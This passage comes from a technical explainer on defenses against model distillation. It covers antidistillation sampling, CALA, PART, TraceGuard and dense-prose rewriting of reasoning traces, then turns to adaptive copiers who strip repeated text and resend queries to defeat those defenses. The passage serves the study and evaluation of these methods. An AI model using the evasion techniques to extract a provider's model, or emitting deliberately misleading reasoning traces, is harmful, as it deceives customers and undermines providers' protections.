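They take this as evidence that the changes are mostly imperceptible. But they report no figures for the undefended teacher, and each test used only 30 samples. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of samples out of 30, so they are approximate at best. If the percentages are roughly right, a customer who reads the reasoning would find something odd in about one answer in four. A copier could notice the same oddities and discard or rewrite those traces before training, but the students in these tests were trained without this step.

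## How does antidistillation sampling poison generated text?

DOGe assumes that text to which a small model assigns low probability will also teach it badly. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead estimates the effect of training on each token. Before the teacher generates a token, the method estimates for every token in the vocabulary whether training on it would make a student better or worse at some task. It then shifts the teacher's choice toward tokens estimated to make the student worse.

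### How much harm would one token do?

The provider first picks a proxy student, with parameters $\theta_P$, and a downstream loss $\ell(\theta_P)$, which measures how badly the proxy performs on the tasks the provider wants to protect. For this loss, Savani and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of a fixed set of text, such as the solutions to a reasoning benchmark.

Suppose a copier trains the proxy on a single token $x$ that follows the text $x_{1:t}$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters to

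$$\theta_P^+=\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$$

The harm done by that token is the resulting change in the downstream loss:

$$\Delta(x)=\ell(\theta_P^+)-\ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, the token made the proxy worse.

In an invented example, the teacher has calculated that Betty has $95 and needs $100, and its next word could be "Subtract", "Well" or "So". The proxy's only parameters are the logits of these three words, and it gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Of the five benchmark solutions at this point, three continue with "Subtract", one with "Well" and one with "So", and $\ell$ is the total loss over all five. With $\eta=0.1$, a training step on "Subtract" changes the loss by −0.095, a step on "Well" by +0.105 and a step on "So" by +0.006. Training on "Well" does the most harm because the proxy already gives that word a probability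 of 0.4, although only one in five benchmark solutions uses it.

Doing this directly is infeasible for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the provider would have to compute 100,000 gradients and run the benchmark 100,000 times to generate one token.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

The calculation becomes simpler for very small steps. As $\eta$ shrinks, the change in loss per unit of step size approaches an inner product of two gradients:

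$$\lim_{\eta\to0}\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta}=\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\;\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

In the example, the gradient of the benchmark loss is (−1, 1, 0), and the gradient of the log-probability of "Well" is (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2). Their inner product is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, close to the 0.105 ÷ 0.1 = 1.05 found above. The inner products for the other two words are −1 and 0.

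Gradient redirection, the defense for image classifiers described earlier, uses the same formula to assign values to classes. In antidistillation sampling, the provider chooses the direction $z$ that raises the benchmark loss fastest.

The provider now needs the benchmark gradient $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ only once, but the formula still seems to call for a separate gradient for every candidate token. Savani and colleagues avoid this by reading the inner product the other way around. It is also the rate at which the log-probability of $x$ changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction $g$. The provider can estimate that rate by moving the parameters a little way in each direction and comparing the results:

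$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\varepsilon g)-\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

In practice, the provider stores two copies of the proxy, one slightly worse at the benchmark and one slightly better. One forward pass through each copy gives log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so two passes per generated token are enough to score every candidate. A candidate gets a high score if the worse copy gives it more probability than the better copy does.

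The paper's algorithm listing has a one-sided version, which compares the worse copy with the original proxy and is less accurate. In the example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gives −1.04, 0.96 and −0.04, while the two-sided version gives exactly −1, 1 and 0.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters more in a large model. If it is too small, rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic can be larger than the difference being measured, and if it is too large, the straight-line approximation fails. Savani and colleagues checked the estimate against exact derivatives on the older language model GPT-2 Large and found a range of intermediate values that worked well. In a test on GSM8K, sampling with the estimate sometimes worked better than with the exact derivative, so the approximation doesn't seem to be what limits the method.

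### Choosing the token

The teacher then samples from

$$q(x)=\frac1Z\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\hat\Delta(x)\Big)$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's parameters, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The paper calls $\hat\Delta$ a penalty term, but a positive value makes a token more likely, since the penalty falls on the student.

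With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the example works out as follows:

| Next word | Teacher | Worse proxy | Better proxy | Penalty term | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.440 | −1 | 0.38 |
| Well | 0.30 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 1 | 0.52 |
| So | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.10 |

For "Subtract", the calculation is $0.6\times e^{-0.5}=0.364$. The other two words give 0.495 and 0.1, and dividing all three values by their sum, 0.959, gives the last column. "Well" is now the most likely word, and the teacher can still reach the right answer after writing it.

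The rule changes token probabilities much more when the top candidates are close than when one is nearly certain. Suppose the teacher gives 99% to the correct digit in a subtraction and 1% to a wrong one, with penalty terms of −1 and 1. At the same strength, the wrong digit's probability rises only to about 2.7%. But if a solution contains 20 such digits, the chance of getting them all right falls from 82% to 58%. These accumulated risks are why the teacher loses accuracy as $\lambda$ grows.

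This derivation simplifies real copying in several ways. It covers one tiny training step on one token, while a copier takes thousands of steps on whole answers. It also leaves out how a token changes the text that follows. The harm is measured on the proxy and may differ for the copier's student. The method adds the penalties to the teacher's scores token by token, so the proxy needs a vocabulary compatible with the teacher's, and the provider can't test against every kind of student. Only experiments can show whether the method still harms a student under real copying conditions.

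### What happened to the students

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the student and proxy came from different model families. They tested the method on GSM8K and MATH, and the latest version of the paper adds MMLU. In the main result, on GSM8K, students fell below the undistilled baseline while the teacher still scored 70%, a far better result than raising the temperature could achieve.

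A provider would care more about milder settings. On GSM8K, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student 52%. Antidistillation sampling that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4% brought the student's down to as low as 40%. Raising the temperature enough to have the same effect on the teacher left the student at about 52%. Results were broadly similar when the teacher and student came from the same family.

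The training curves fit the theory. While a student model trained on poisoned traces, its loss on those traces fell as usual, but its loss on held-out data rose. Someone copying the model who tracked only the training loss would not notice the problem.

The paper also includes permutation sampling, a stricter control than temperature. It computes the same penalty terms, then shuffles them among the tokens and flips their signs at random. This keeps the size of the disturbance but destroys the information about which tokens do harm, so it tests whether the gradient calculation is worth doing.

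Dao and colleagues later reran antidistillation sampling with the same three models as a baseline for their own defense, CALA. Their GSM8K results, averaged over three runs, support the main finding. The undistilled student scored 43.5%. The distilled student scored 50.8% when the teacher scored 79.1%, and 40.4% when the teacher scored 66.3%. By linear interpolation, the distilled student would match the undistilled one when the teacher scored about 70%.

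Dao and colleagues did not reproduce the gains at mild settings. When the teacher scored about 89%, the student scored 60.5% under antidistillation sampling and 57.5% under ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9. On MMLU, when the teacher scored 68.0%, the student scored 49.4%, far above the 40% in the original paper. Temperature may explain part of the discrepancy, since Dao and colleagues ran the defense at 0.9 or 1.0 and Savani and colleagues ran it at 0.6. Even so, the method's effect at full or nearly full teacher accuracy is much less certain than its effect at 70%.

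The strength is also hard to set because the same $\lambda$ can reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tested the method while developing a competing defense. At $\lambda=0.08$, the teacher's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 53.8% on MATH but from 88.9% to 38.6% on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it fell from 43.4% to 33.8%. One reason may be that the penalty terms grow with the length of $g$, which depends on the benchmark and the proxy. A provider would have to tune the strength for each kind of question and then recognize which kind a customer is asking.

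### Nonsense before a correct answer

Savani and colleagues published sample traces of the defended text at several settings. At a setting where the teacher scores 82.0%, a solution to a problem about Betty's wallet reads normally until near the end, where she becomes "Stingy Betty". At 70.8%, close to the setting of the main result, the reasoning for a problem about a painter's sales begins "XML-Rpc fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" and then includes an apology for being unable to help with sales calculations. After the reasoning ends, the teacher solves the problem step by step and gets the right answer, $1,200. At 28.4%, the trace contains long runs of repeated Chinese characters but still ends in a correct answer.

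In one example of the anti-distillation hacking that Dao and colleagues described, about 900 Chinese characters separate a short, correct calculation from the final answer.

To measure how common this is, Hartman and colleagues generated traces for 2,470 MATH problems with the same teacher and proxy as in the original paper. They called a trace degenerate if one token appeared at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats.

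| | Undefended | Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 1,307 | 1,535 |
| Share of tokens that are back-to-back repetition | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Longest run of one token, on average | 1.7 | 281.6 |
| Degenerate traces | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Traces that reached the 2,048-token limit | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| Traces with a correct final answer | 56.0% | 36.3% |

The defended traces were longer but contained about 30% less non-repeated text. The low token limit makes the results somewhat worse than they would be in practice, since it also cut off half of the undefended traces.

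These figures also cast doubt on how well teacher accuracy measures utility. In the original experiments, the researchers added a phrase like "Final Answer" after the trace, let the model write up to 32 more tokens, and scored what it put in the answer box. Dao and colleagues did the same. A teacher stuck repeating one word can therefore still be marked correct, but a customer would receive pages of that word and perhaps no answer. The 70% in the main GSM8K result probably overstates the accuracy a customer would get.

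The derivation suggests that the nonsense arises partly because the direction $g$ is fixed, so a token that moves the proxy the wrong way in one problem may well do so in the next. This fits the examples that Dao and colleagues print, in which variations on "piston" fill the traces for problems about books on a shelf, a weekly allowance and milk from cows. The rule also scores every token in the vocabulary, so a large enough penalty term can raise the probability of a token that the teacher would almost never write. Once that token is in the text, the teacher has to continue from it, and language models easily start repeating what they have just written.

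A comparison by Dao and colleagues suggests that the gradient calculation in antidistillation sampling harms students more than garbled text alone would. They asked GPT-4o mini to rate the fluency of traces from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the mathematics was right. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5 produced traces with a fluency of 37 and lowered the teacher's accuracy to 59.8%, yet the student still reached 56.1%. Antidistillation sampling at its strongest setting also produced traces with a fluency of 37, with a teacher accuracy of 66.3%, but the student reached only 40.4%. The two kinds of garbled text may still differ in ways that the fluency score doesn't capture.

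Javaheri and colleagues are more skeptical. Using a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, they found that settings strong enough to hurt the student usually degraded the teacher significantly too. Their strongest setting cut the teacher's accuracy by 86% in relative terms, and they attribute the student's lasting losses at that setting to learning from a very bad teacher. At weaker settings, further training almost closed the gap. A copier can also easily filter out visible nonsense.

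### Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters

Antidistillation sampling is also slow. On one graphics processor, Dao and colleagues measured 89.2 seconds for a batch of 64 answers, versus 25.8 seconds for the undefended teacher. Running the proxy reduced the speed from 829 to 465 tokens per second. Multiplying speed by time implies that the defended batch also contained almost twice as many tokens, so longer, nonsensical answers account for about half of the slowdown. Peak memory use nearly doubled, from 20 to 39 gigabytes.

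Their alternative, CALA, uses the proxy only during training. The provider freezes the teacher and trains a small adapter $A_\theta$, which reads the teacher's final internal state $h_t$ and adds a correction to the original logits $\tilde z_t$:

$$z_t=\tilde z_t+A_\theta(h_t)$$

The training data are 6,800 math problems with the teacher's own solutions. For each batch, the provider computes how a proxy student with parameters $\phi$ would learn from those solutions, then moves it a short distance $\rho$ the opposite way:

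$$\phi^+=\phi+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\phi\mathcal L(\phi)}{\lVert\nabla_\phi\mathcal L(\phi)\rVert}$$

$\mathcal L$ is the proxy's ordinary loss on the solutions, so $\phi^+$ is a version of the proxy that is slightly worse at imitating the teacher. The adapter learns to pull the teacher's probabilities toward those of this worse proxy, especially at positions where the proxy's predictions are uncertain. The provider then discards $\phi^+$ and repeats the process with the next batch.

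To keep the text readable, CALA compares the models only on the worse proxy's 50 most likely tokens, so the adapter gets no direct reward for promoting a word like "piston" where both models give it a low probability. Two further terms constrain the adapter. One penalizes departures from the teacher's original probabilities, again on the 50 most likely tokens. The other keeps the output compatible with a prediction read from one of the teacher's middle layers. Dao and colleagues argue that such a layer reflects smoother, more general language patterns than the final one.

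The aims of protecting the model and keeping it useful often conflict. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the protective loss and $g_u$ the gradient of the two terms that preserve utility. A fixed weighting could let $g_u$ cancel the protection, so CALA trains on $g_u+w\,g_a$ and recalculates the weight $w$ at every step:

$$w=\max(0,\,\kappa-s),\qquad s=\frac{g_a\cdot g_u}{g_a\cdot g_a}$$

Here $s$ measures how much protection $g_u$ already provides, and $\kappa$ is the minimum the provider wants.

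Suppose $g_a=(1,0)$, $g_u=(-1,2)$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the value used in the experiments. Following $g_u$ alone would undo the protection, because its first entry is negative. The formula gives $s=-1$ and $w=1.5$, so the combined gradient is $g_u + w g_a = (0.5, 2)$. If $g_u$ were $(0.8, 2)$, it would already give enough protection, and $w$ would be zero. Dao and colleagues prove that, apart from a tiny constant they add to the denominator, adding $w g_a$ is the smallest change to $g_u$ that guarantees a minimum amount of protection at each step.

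When the model is in use, the provider multiplies the adapter's correction by a strength $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A strength of zero leaves the teacher unchanged. The provider doesn't have to run a proxy, so a batch takes 31.5 seconds and peak memory use hardly changes.

### Does the text stay readable?

The GSM8K comparison covers four strengths of each defense. Accuracies are in percent, and all figures are averages over three runs:

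| Strength | Teacher, sampling | Student, sampling | Fluency, sampling | Teacher, CALA | Student, CALA | Fluency, CALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96 | 89.4 | 56.1 | 98 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94 |
| 3 | 79.1 | 50.8 | 65 | 79.9 | 47.7 | 88 |
| 4 (strongest) | 66.3 | 40.4 | 37 | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79 |

At the three milder strengths, CALA's students scored three to four and a half points lower. The fluency gap is much wider and grows with strength. Some of that gap may come from the sampling settings. CALA ran at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.75 and chose only among the 50 most likely tokens, while antidistillation sampling ran at 0.9 or 1.0. A lower temperature and a similar cutoff might also remove much of the nonsense from antidistillation sampling's output.

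CALA's advantage over ordinary sampling is also small at the mildest strength, where it matters most. Its students averaged 56.1% there, against 57.5% for ordinary sampling with the teacher at the same accuracy, a difference within the variation between runs. Only the strongest setting pushed students below the undistilled baseline of 43.5%, and it lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 points. The teacher's accuracy is also sensitive to $\delta$ near that setting, falling from 79.9% to 68.2% when $\delta$ rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

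The evidence that each part of the method contributes is weak. In single runs with the teacher scoring 65% to 67%, the student scored 34.2% under full CALA, 41.0% when the proxy skipped its backward step, and 42.0% without the conflict-aware weighting. But full CALA averaged 39.2% over three runs at that setting, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

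Results also depend on the student. Against Gemma-2-2B, CALA did better than antidistillation sampling at every strength, by four to eight points. Against Qwen2.5-3B, the two were about equal at mild strengths, but CALA was much weaker at the strongest setting, where the student reached 67.7%, higher than the defended teacher's 65.1%. CALA did worst against this student, which is odd because CALA's proxy was a smaller model from the same family.

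Another test measured whether the protection carries over to new subjects. The adapter was still the one trained on mathematics, but the student learned from MMLU traces, and both teacher and student were tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When both teachers scored 37.9%, the student scored 27.2% under CALA and 31.2% under antidistillation sampling. At another point where the teachers' scores matched, the student scored 23.3% and 23.1%. Random guessing gets 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so these students had learned too little for the comparison to be very informative.

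Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. Dao and colleagues checked 50 traces each from CALA and antidistillation sampling by hand, without knowing which defense had produced each trace, at settings where both teachers scored about 79%. They judged the reasoning fully valid in 36 of the CALA traces and 31 of the antidistillation sampling traces, a difference that could easily be chance. Among traces with a correct answer, the reasoning was faulty in 6 of 42 for CALA and 9 of 40 for antidistillation sampling. They did not check undefended traces, so it is unclear how many of these faults the defenses caused.

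CALA produces artifacts of its own. The word "absurd" appears in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and one trace repeats its entire reasoning word for word. In an example from the strongest setting, the reasoning consists of about a thousand blank lines, followed by a wrong answer.

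## Can reasoning be rewritten so that people can use it and students cannot?

Antidistillation sampling can disrupt the teacher's reasoning as it generates the trace. A provider can instead let the teacher finish normally and then edit the trace, leaving the final answer unchanged. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that such edits can also be added to a sampling defense.

The table shows an invented trace for the question "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?", followed by three possible edits:

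| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Original | Okay, 4 trays of 12. That makes 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. Wait, do the 30 come from one tray or from the total? From the total. So 48 − 30 = 18. |
| Self-talk removed, results first | There are 48 rolls in total, since 4 × 12 = 48. The 30 sold rolls come from the total. That leaves 18 rolls: 48 − 30 = 18. |
| "Wait" sentence deleted | Okay, 4 trays of 12. That makes 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. From the total. So 48 − 30 = 18. |
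| Dense, formal prose | The residual inventory is the aggregate yield of the trays, diminished by the quantity relinquished through sale: 18. |

### Removing self-talk and putting results first

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called PART. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts intermediate results before the working that supports them.

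The case for removing self-talk comes from the training loss. If a student gives the teacher's next token a probability of $p_y$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the student's logits is

$$\sum_i p_i^2+1-2p_y$$

If a student gives the correct next token probability $p_y$, and the vocabulary has only two words, the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the logits is 0.02 when $p_y=0.9$ and 1.62 when $p_y=0.1$. Unexpected tokens therefore account for most of the learning. Ding and colleagues found that students kept giving words like "Hmm" and "Wait" unusually low probabilities throughout training. They conclude that these words strongly influence the student but give a human reader very little information.

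The reordering relies on a difference between reading and writing. People can easily read a result before its proof, as they do in mathematics textbooks. A student that learns this order has to produce the result before writing any working, such as "48" before "4 × 12" in the example.

GPT-4o made the edits, one segment of a trace at a time. Ding and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate them, which would add about 4% to the computing cost of a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows students' average scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science, in percent, after training on about 17,000 traces:

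| Student | Original traces | PART traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8 | 63.7 |

The largest student lost 9% of its score, and the others lost 15% to 20%. PART is therefore a weak defense against a well-funded copier, who would probably use a large student. On AIME 2024, the largest student still scored 46.9%, down from 54.2%. The comparison has no undistilled baseline, so it doesn't show how much of distillation's benefit PART removed.

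More data didn't make up for the edits. The 7B student averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 edited traces from another collection, less than it had scored with 17,000 original ones. But all these students trained on the edited text without changing it, and Ding and colleagues did not test a copier who tries to undo the edits.

### Deleting a few important sentences

The competing defense in *Hiding in Plain Sight* began as TraceGuard, which Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Protecting the Trace*. TraceGuard deletes up to $k$ sentences in the trace that begin with words like "Wait", "Hold on" or "Alternatively", and it needs no model to do this.

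Those words are an easy way to find what earlier research called "thought anchors", the few sentences that most affect the reasoning that follows. Many of these sentences state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step. Hartman and colleagues expect a student model to learn less when these sentences are missing.

They tested this on MATH with a teacher that scored 73.8%. Deleting more sentences generally lowered the accuracy of two students, with diminishing returns, and deleting random sentences did much less harm. But both students were weak, scoring 20.9% and 20.1% after training on the original traces. A third student scored only 7.8% and showed no clear trend.

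The later version picks sentences by how much attention the model gives them further on in the trace. With $k=10$, it shortened MATH traces by 22% on average. On MMLU-Pro it didn't reduce the students' accuracy.

### Should the edits be hard to notice?

Hartman and colleagues argue that a defense should be hard to detect, since a copier who notices it can change tactics. To show that fewer changes are safer, they consider adding random noise to the teacher's logits at $k$ positions. If the noise at each position has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$, the expected KL divergence from the teacher's normal output is at most

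$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}$$

This bound assumes independent noise, but TraceGuard deletes whole sentences. The later version adds a bound for $k$ deletions, $k\,m\log(1/\gamma)$, where $m$ is the number of previous tokens the model uses and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability it gives any token. Each remaining token can contribute at most $\log(1/\gamma)$ anyway, so for a trace of 1,024 tokens with ten deletions, the new bound is informative only if the model uses fewer than about 100 previous tokens, and modern language models use thousands.

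On MMLU-Pro, ten deletions per trace increased the text's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it) by a factor of 2.2, and thirty increased it by a factor of 14. A copier who screens for odd text might well notice the increase.

Ding and colleagues see detectability as an advantage. PART cuts the share of self-talk keywords from 2.9% to 0.4%, and a simple threshold on that share identified 88.3% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They suggest that a provider could use this to recognize students trained on its edited traces, much like a watermark. But the copier can also detect the defense by counting the same words in the traces it receives.

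### Rewriting in dense prose

Ma and colleagues used an automated search to look for the way of rewriting traces that most harms students trained on them. One language model proposed instructions, and another, gpt-oss-120b, used each of them to rewrite 100 GSM8K traces. They then trained three proxy students on the rewritten traces and measured how much accuracy the students lost. After five rounds, the most harmful instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would be unclear to non-specialists, with no mention of distillation.

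They also tried editing traces with gradients. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Starting from the embeddings $E_0$ of the original trace, this method repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases a proxy student's loss:

$$E_{j+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(E_j+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{E_j}\mathcal L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every number within $\epsilon$ of its original value. After ten steps, the method replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. It changed an average of more than 100 tokens per GSM8K trace, but harmed students much less than the written instructions did.

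*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind DOGe) gets a similar result through a longer process. A small model first reduces the trace to a skeleton that lists the main steps and their dependencies. A simple program then merges up to four steps into one, combining steps that have the same prerequisites or follow directly from each other. Finally, the teacher turns the merged skeleton back into prose, and the program attaches the original answer.

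The method's rationale comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that poor presentation uses up mental capacity that human learners need for the material. Li and colleagues try to make the presentation as unhelpful as possible for a student model. In their instructions for the last stage, they discourage complete calculations and words like "therefore", and ask for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical" style. The wording of that style request is almost the same as in Ma and colleagues' winning instruction.

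Both teams used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher. The table gives the students' accuracies in percent:

| Student and test | Ma and colleagues, original | Ma and colleagues, rewritten | Li and colleagues, original | Li and colleagues, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 35.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 66.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 74.2 | 11.2 |
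| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 44.3 | 12.5 |

These losses are far larger than PART's. The largest in Ma and colleagues' experiments is 61.3 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. They conclude that stronger students lose more accuracy because they learn the corrupted patterns better. On GSM8K, however, all three students lost between 80% and 85% of their accuracy, so the stronger ones lost more points mostly because they started with higher accuracy. The effect is clearer on MATH, where the relative loss rises from 35% for the weakest student to 69% for the strongest.

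The headline result also relied on a rewriter about 17 times the size of the teacher. The rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which raised the accuracy customers would see by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. A company defending its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting. With a rewriter of the teacher's own size, the Llama-3.2-3B student's accuracy still fell from 57.7% to 30.2%, while the teacher's dropped by less than a point. When gpt-oss-120b served as both teacher and rewriter, the student's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

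A score of 8.6% overstates the protection, since a copier would discard a student that scored this low. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama model scored 43.5% without distillation. If that baseline applies here, rewriting denies the copier a gain of about 14 points.

Li and colleagues tested only students trained on all the edited text, without filtering. Ma and colleagues also tested copiers who paraphrased the traces or gave more weight to informative steps, and neither method restored the students' accuracy.

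The comparison in *Answer-then-Edit* also includes DOGe, which was much less effective there than in its original paper. With the same teacher, it lowered the Llama-3.2-1B student's GSM8K accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 12.9 points in the original paper. DOGe's sensitivity to its strength setting may explain the difference.

### What makes a trace teachable?

PART and TraceGuard remove many of the same words for opposite reasons. PART removes "Wait" because Ding and colleagues consider it uninformative, while TraceGuard removes it because Hartman and colleagues think it often introduces one of the most important sentences in a trace. The second explanation seems more plausible to the extent that a student that learns to write "Wait" also learns to check its work. PART's published results can't show which explanation is right because they measure its two edits together.

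The defense in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) adds a fixed direction to the teacher's internal activations as it writes, which pushes it toward an unusual style. The defense switches among four such styles. One makes the teacher follow a wrong path before correcting itself, which adds the kind of backtracking that TraceGuard deletes, yet the paper reports that the defense consistently harms students. Perhaps artificial detours teach less than real ones, or perhaps any large departure from the teacher's normal writing harms students.

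Style alone doesn't seem to explain the large losses from dense prose. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to solve problems directly in dense, technical language, students' accuracy stayed within 3% of what they reached with ordinary traces, though the teacher may not have followed the instruction closely. The losses came from the rewriting step, possibly because it leaves out intermediate results.

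That would fit several of the other findings. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it needs to write down intermediate results to solve longer problems. Bare answers omit those results, and PART puts them before the working that produces them. On GSM8K, students trained on Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces did only 2 to 8 points better than students trained on answers alone.

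Li and colleagues' ablation test gives partial support. Training the Llama-3.2-3B student on the bare skeleton lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 66.3% to 44.3%. Turning the skeleton into dense prose lowered accuracy to 24.5%, and merging steps before writing the prose lowered it to 19.0%. Condensing the working into a skeleton accounts for a little under half of the total loss.

None of these explanations fits an example in Li and colleagues' paper, which asks how many paws 12 circus dogs have on the ground. The edited trace is chatty and gives every calculation in order: 6 × 2 = 12, 6 × 4 = 24 and 12 + 24 = 36. The teacher is a reasoning model, and it seems to have worked through the problem again while rewriting the skeleton. If many traces look like this, it is unclear why students learn so little from them.

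The four methods mainly change the wording, order or amount of detail and don't depend on false steps, although a rewriter can introduce errors by accident. These edits are safer for readers than deliberate mistakes would be, but they leave correct information in the trace for a copier to recover.

### Can a reader still see how the answer was reached?

As with poisoned sampling, teacher accuracy doesn't measure whether people can use the rewritten reasoning. An editor could delete all the reasoning without lowering the score, as long as it left the final answer alone.

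PART has the best evidence of readability. Ding and colleagues split the original traces into pieces and found similar text in the edited versions for 91% of them, compared with 18% when they replaced each segment with a summary. This test matches a sentence even if it has moved, so it doesn't measure whether the new order is harder to follow.

The evaluation of PART also included 31 questionnaires, each comparing four pairs of traces. Most participants found PART's traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. But judging how informative a trace looks is easier than using it, so a stricter test would be whether readers can find a mistake planted in a trace.

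The evidence on dense prose comes from language models acting as judges. Ma and colleagues had one rate 150 MATH traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The original traces averaged 4.01 out of 5, the rewritten ones 3.83, those from antidistillation sampling 2.71 and those from DOGe 2.40. Li and colleagues report that their edits lowered naturalness by at most 6.2%.

These scores probably overstate how useful the traces are to ordinary customers. A language model reads technical jargon easily, and Ma and colleagues' best instruction is to write text that non-specialists will struggle with. The judges also did not check whether the edited trace matched the original reasoning. When the larger rewriter corrects a mistake, the customer gets a better answer, but the trace describes reasoning that the teacher never did.

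The first version of TraceGuard had no readability test. For the later version, a language-model judge rated the readability of undefended MMLU-Pro traces 4.42 out of 5, traces with up to ten deletions 3.67, and traces with up to thirty 1.96. Even when the remaining text reads smoothly, deleting the sentences that express doubt makes the model look more certain than it was. A customer who reads traces to decide which answers to double-check would lose some of the most useful warnings.

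## Do poisoned outputs still work against an attacker who adapts?

Most results so far come from tests against copiers who ask each question once and train on every response without checking it. A real copier can check the responses first and, if they contain long runs of one word, delete those runs, ask again or change how the student learns. Tests without these countermeasures show the most a defense could achieve. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark study of several defenses, describes its own results as upper bounds for this reason.

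Libon and colleagues note that defenses in other areas of machine-learning security passed tests against fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers later broke them. These included defenses against manipulated images, programs that imitate artists' styles, and prompts that trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Three studies from 2026 look for the same weakness in anti-distillation defenses. All three test antidistillation sampling, which biases the teacher toward tokens likely to harm a student model.

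### What can the copier do?

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Libon and colleagues define one by a query budget (the total number of API calls the attacker can make), a data budget (the number of distinct prompts the attacker has) and an interface. They set no limit on work done on the attacker's own computers, because the provider can't control it.

The prompt budget and the call budget differ because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers. A copier with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 calls can send every prompt twice, or resend only those whose first answer was wrong, while a copier with 10,000 prompts and 5,000 calls has to choose which prompts to send.

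The interface covers what the caller can set, such as the temperature or the first words of the response. It also covers what the provider does to the text before returning it, such as filtering or summarizing, and whether the provider returns anything besides text.

Most earlier evaluations used the same unstated threat model, in which the copier had exactly as many calls as prompts, saw only text, and trained on it unchanged. The size of the benchmark determined the number of calls, regardless of how many a copier could afford.

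### Cleaning the traces and asking again

Libon and colleagues repeated the original GSM8K experiment on antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 prompts. They focused on five strength settings for the defense that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

The weakest copier tested made one call per prompt and deleted repeated characters, lines and phrases before training. In the original evaluation, the defense's stronger settings pushed the student below the undistilled baseline, which suggested that the traces were useless for training. After the deletions, the student beat the baseline at all five settings. The attack required no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defense works.

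Other ways of cleaning the traces gave mixed results. When GPT-4o mini also picked out stray tokens to delete, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost. GPT-4o mini could only delete tokens, so it couldn't add knowledge of its own. Removing traces with wrong answers helped only slightly, and deleting words to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse.

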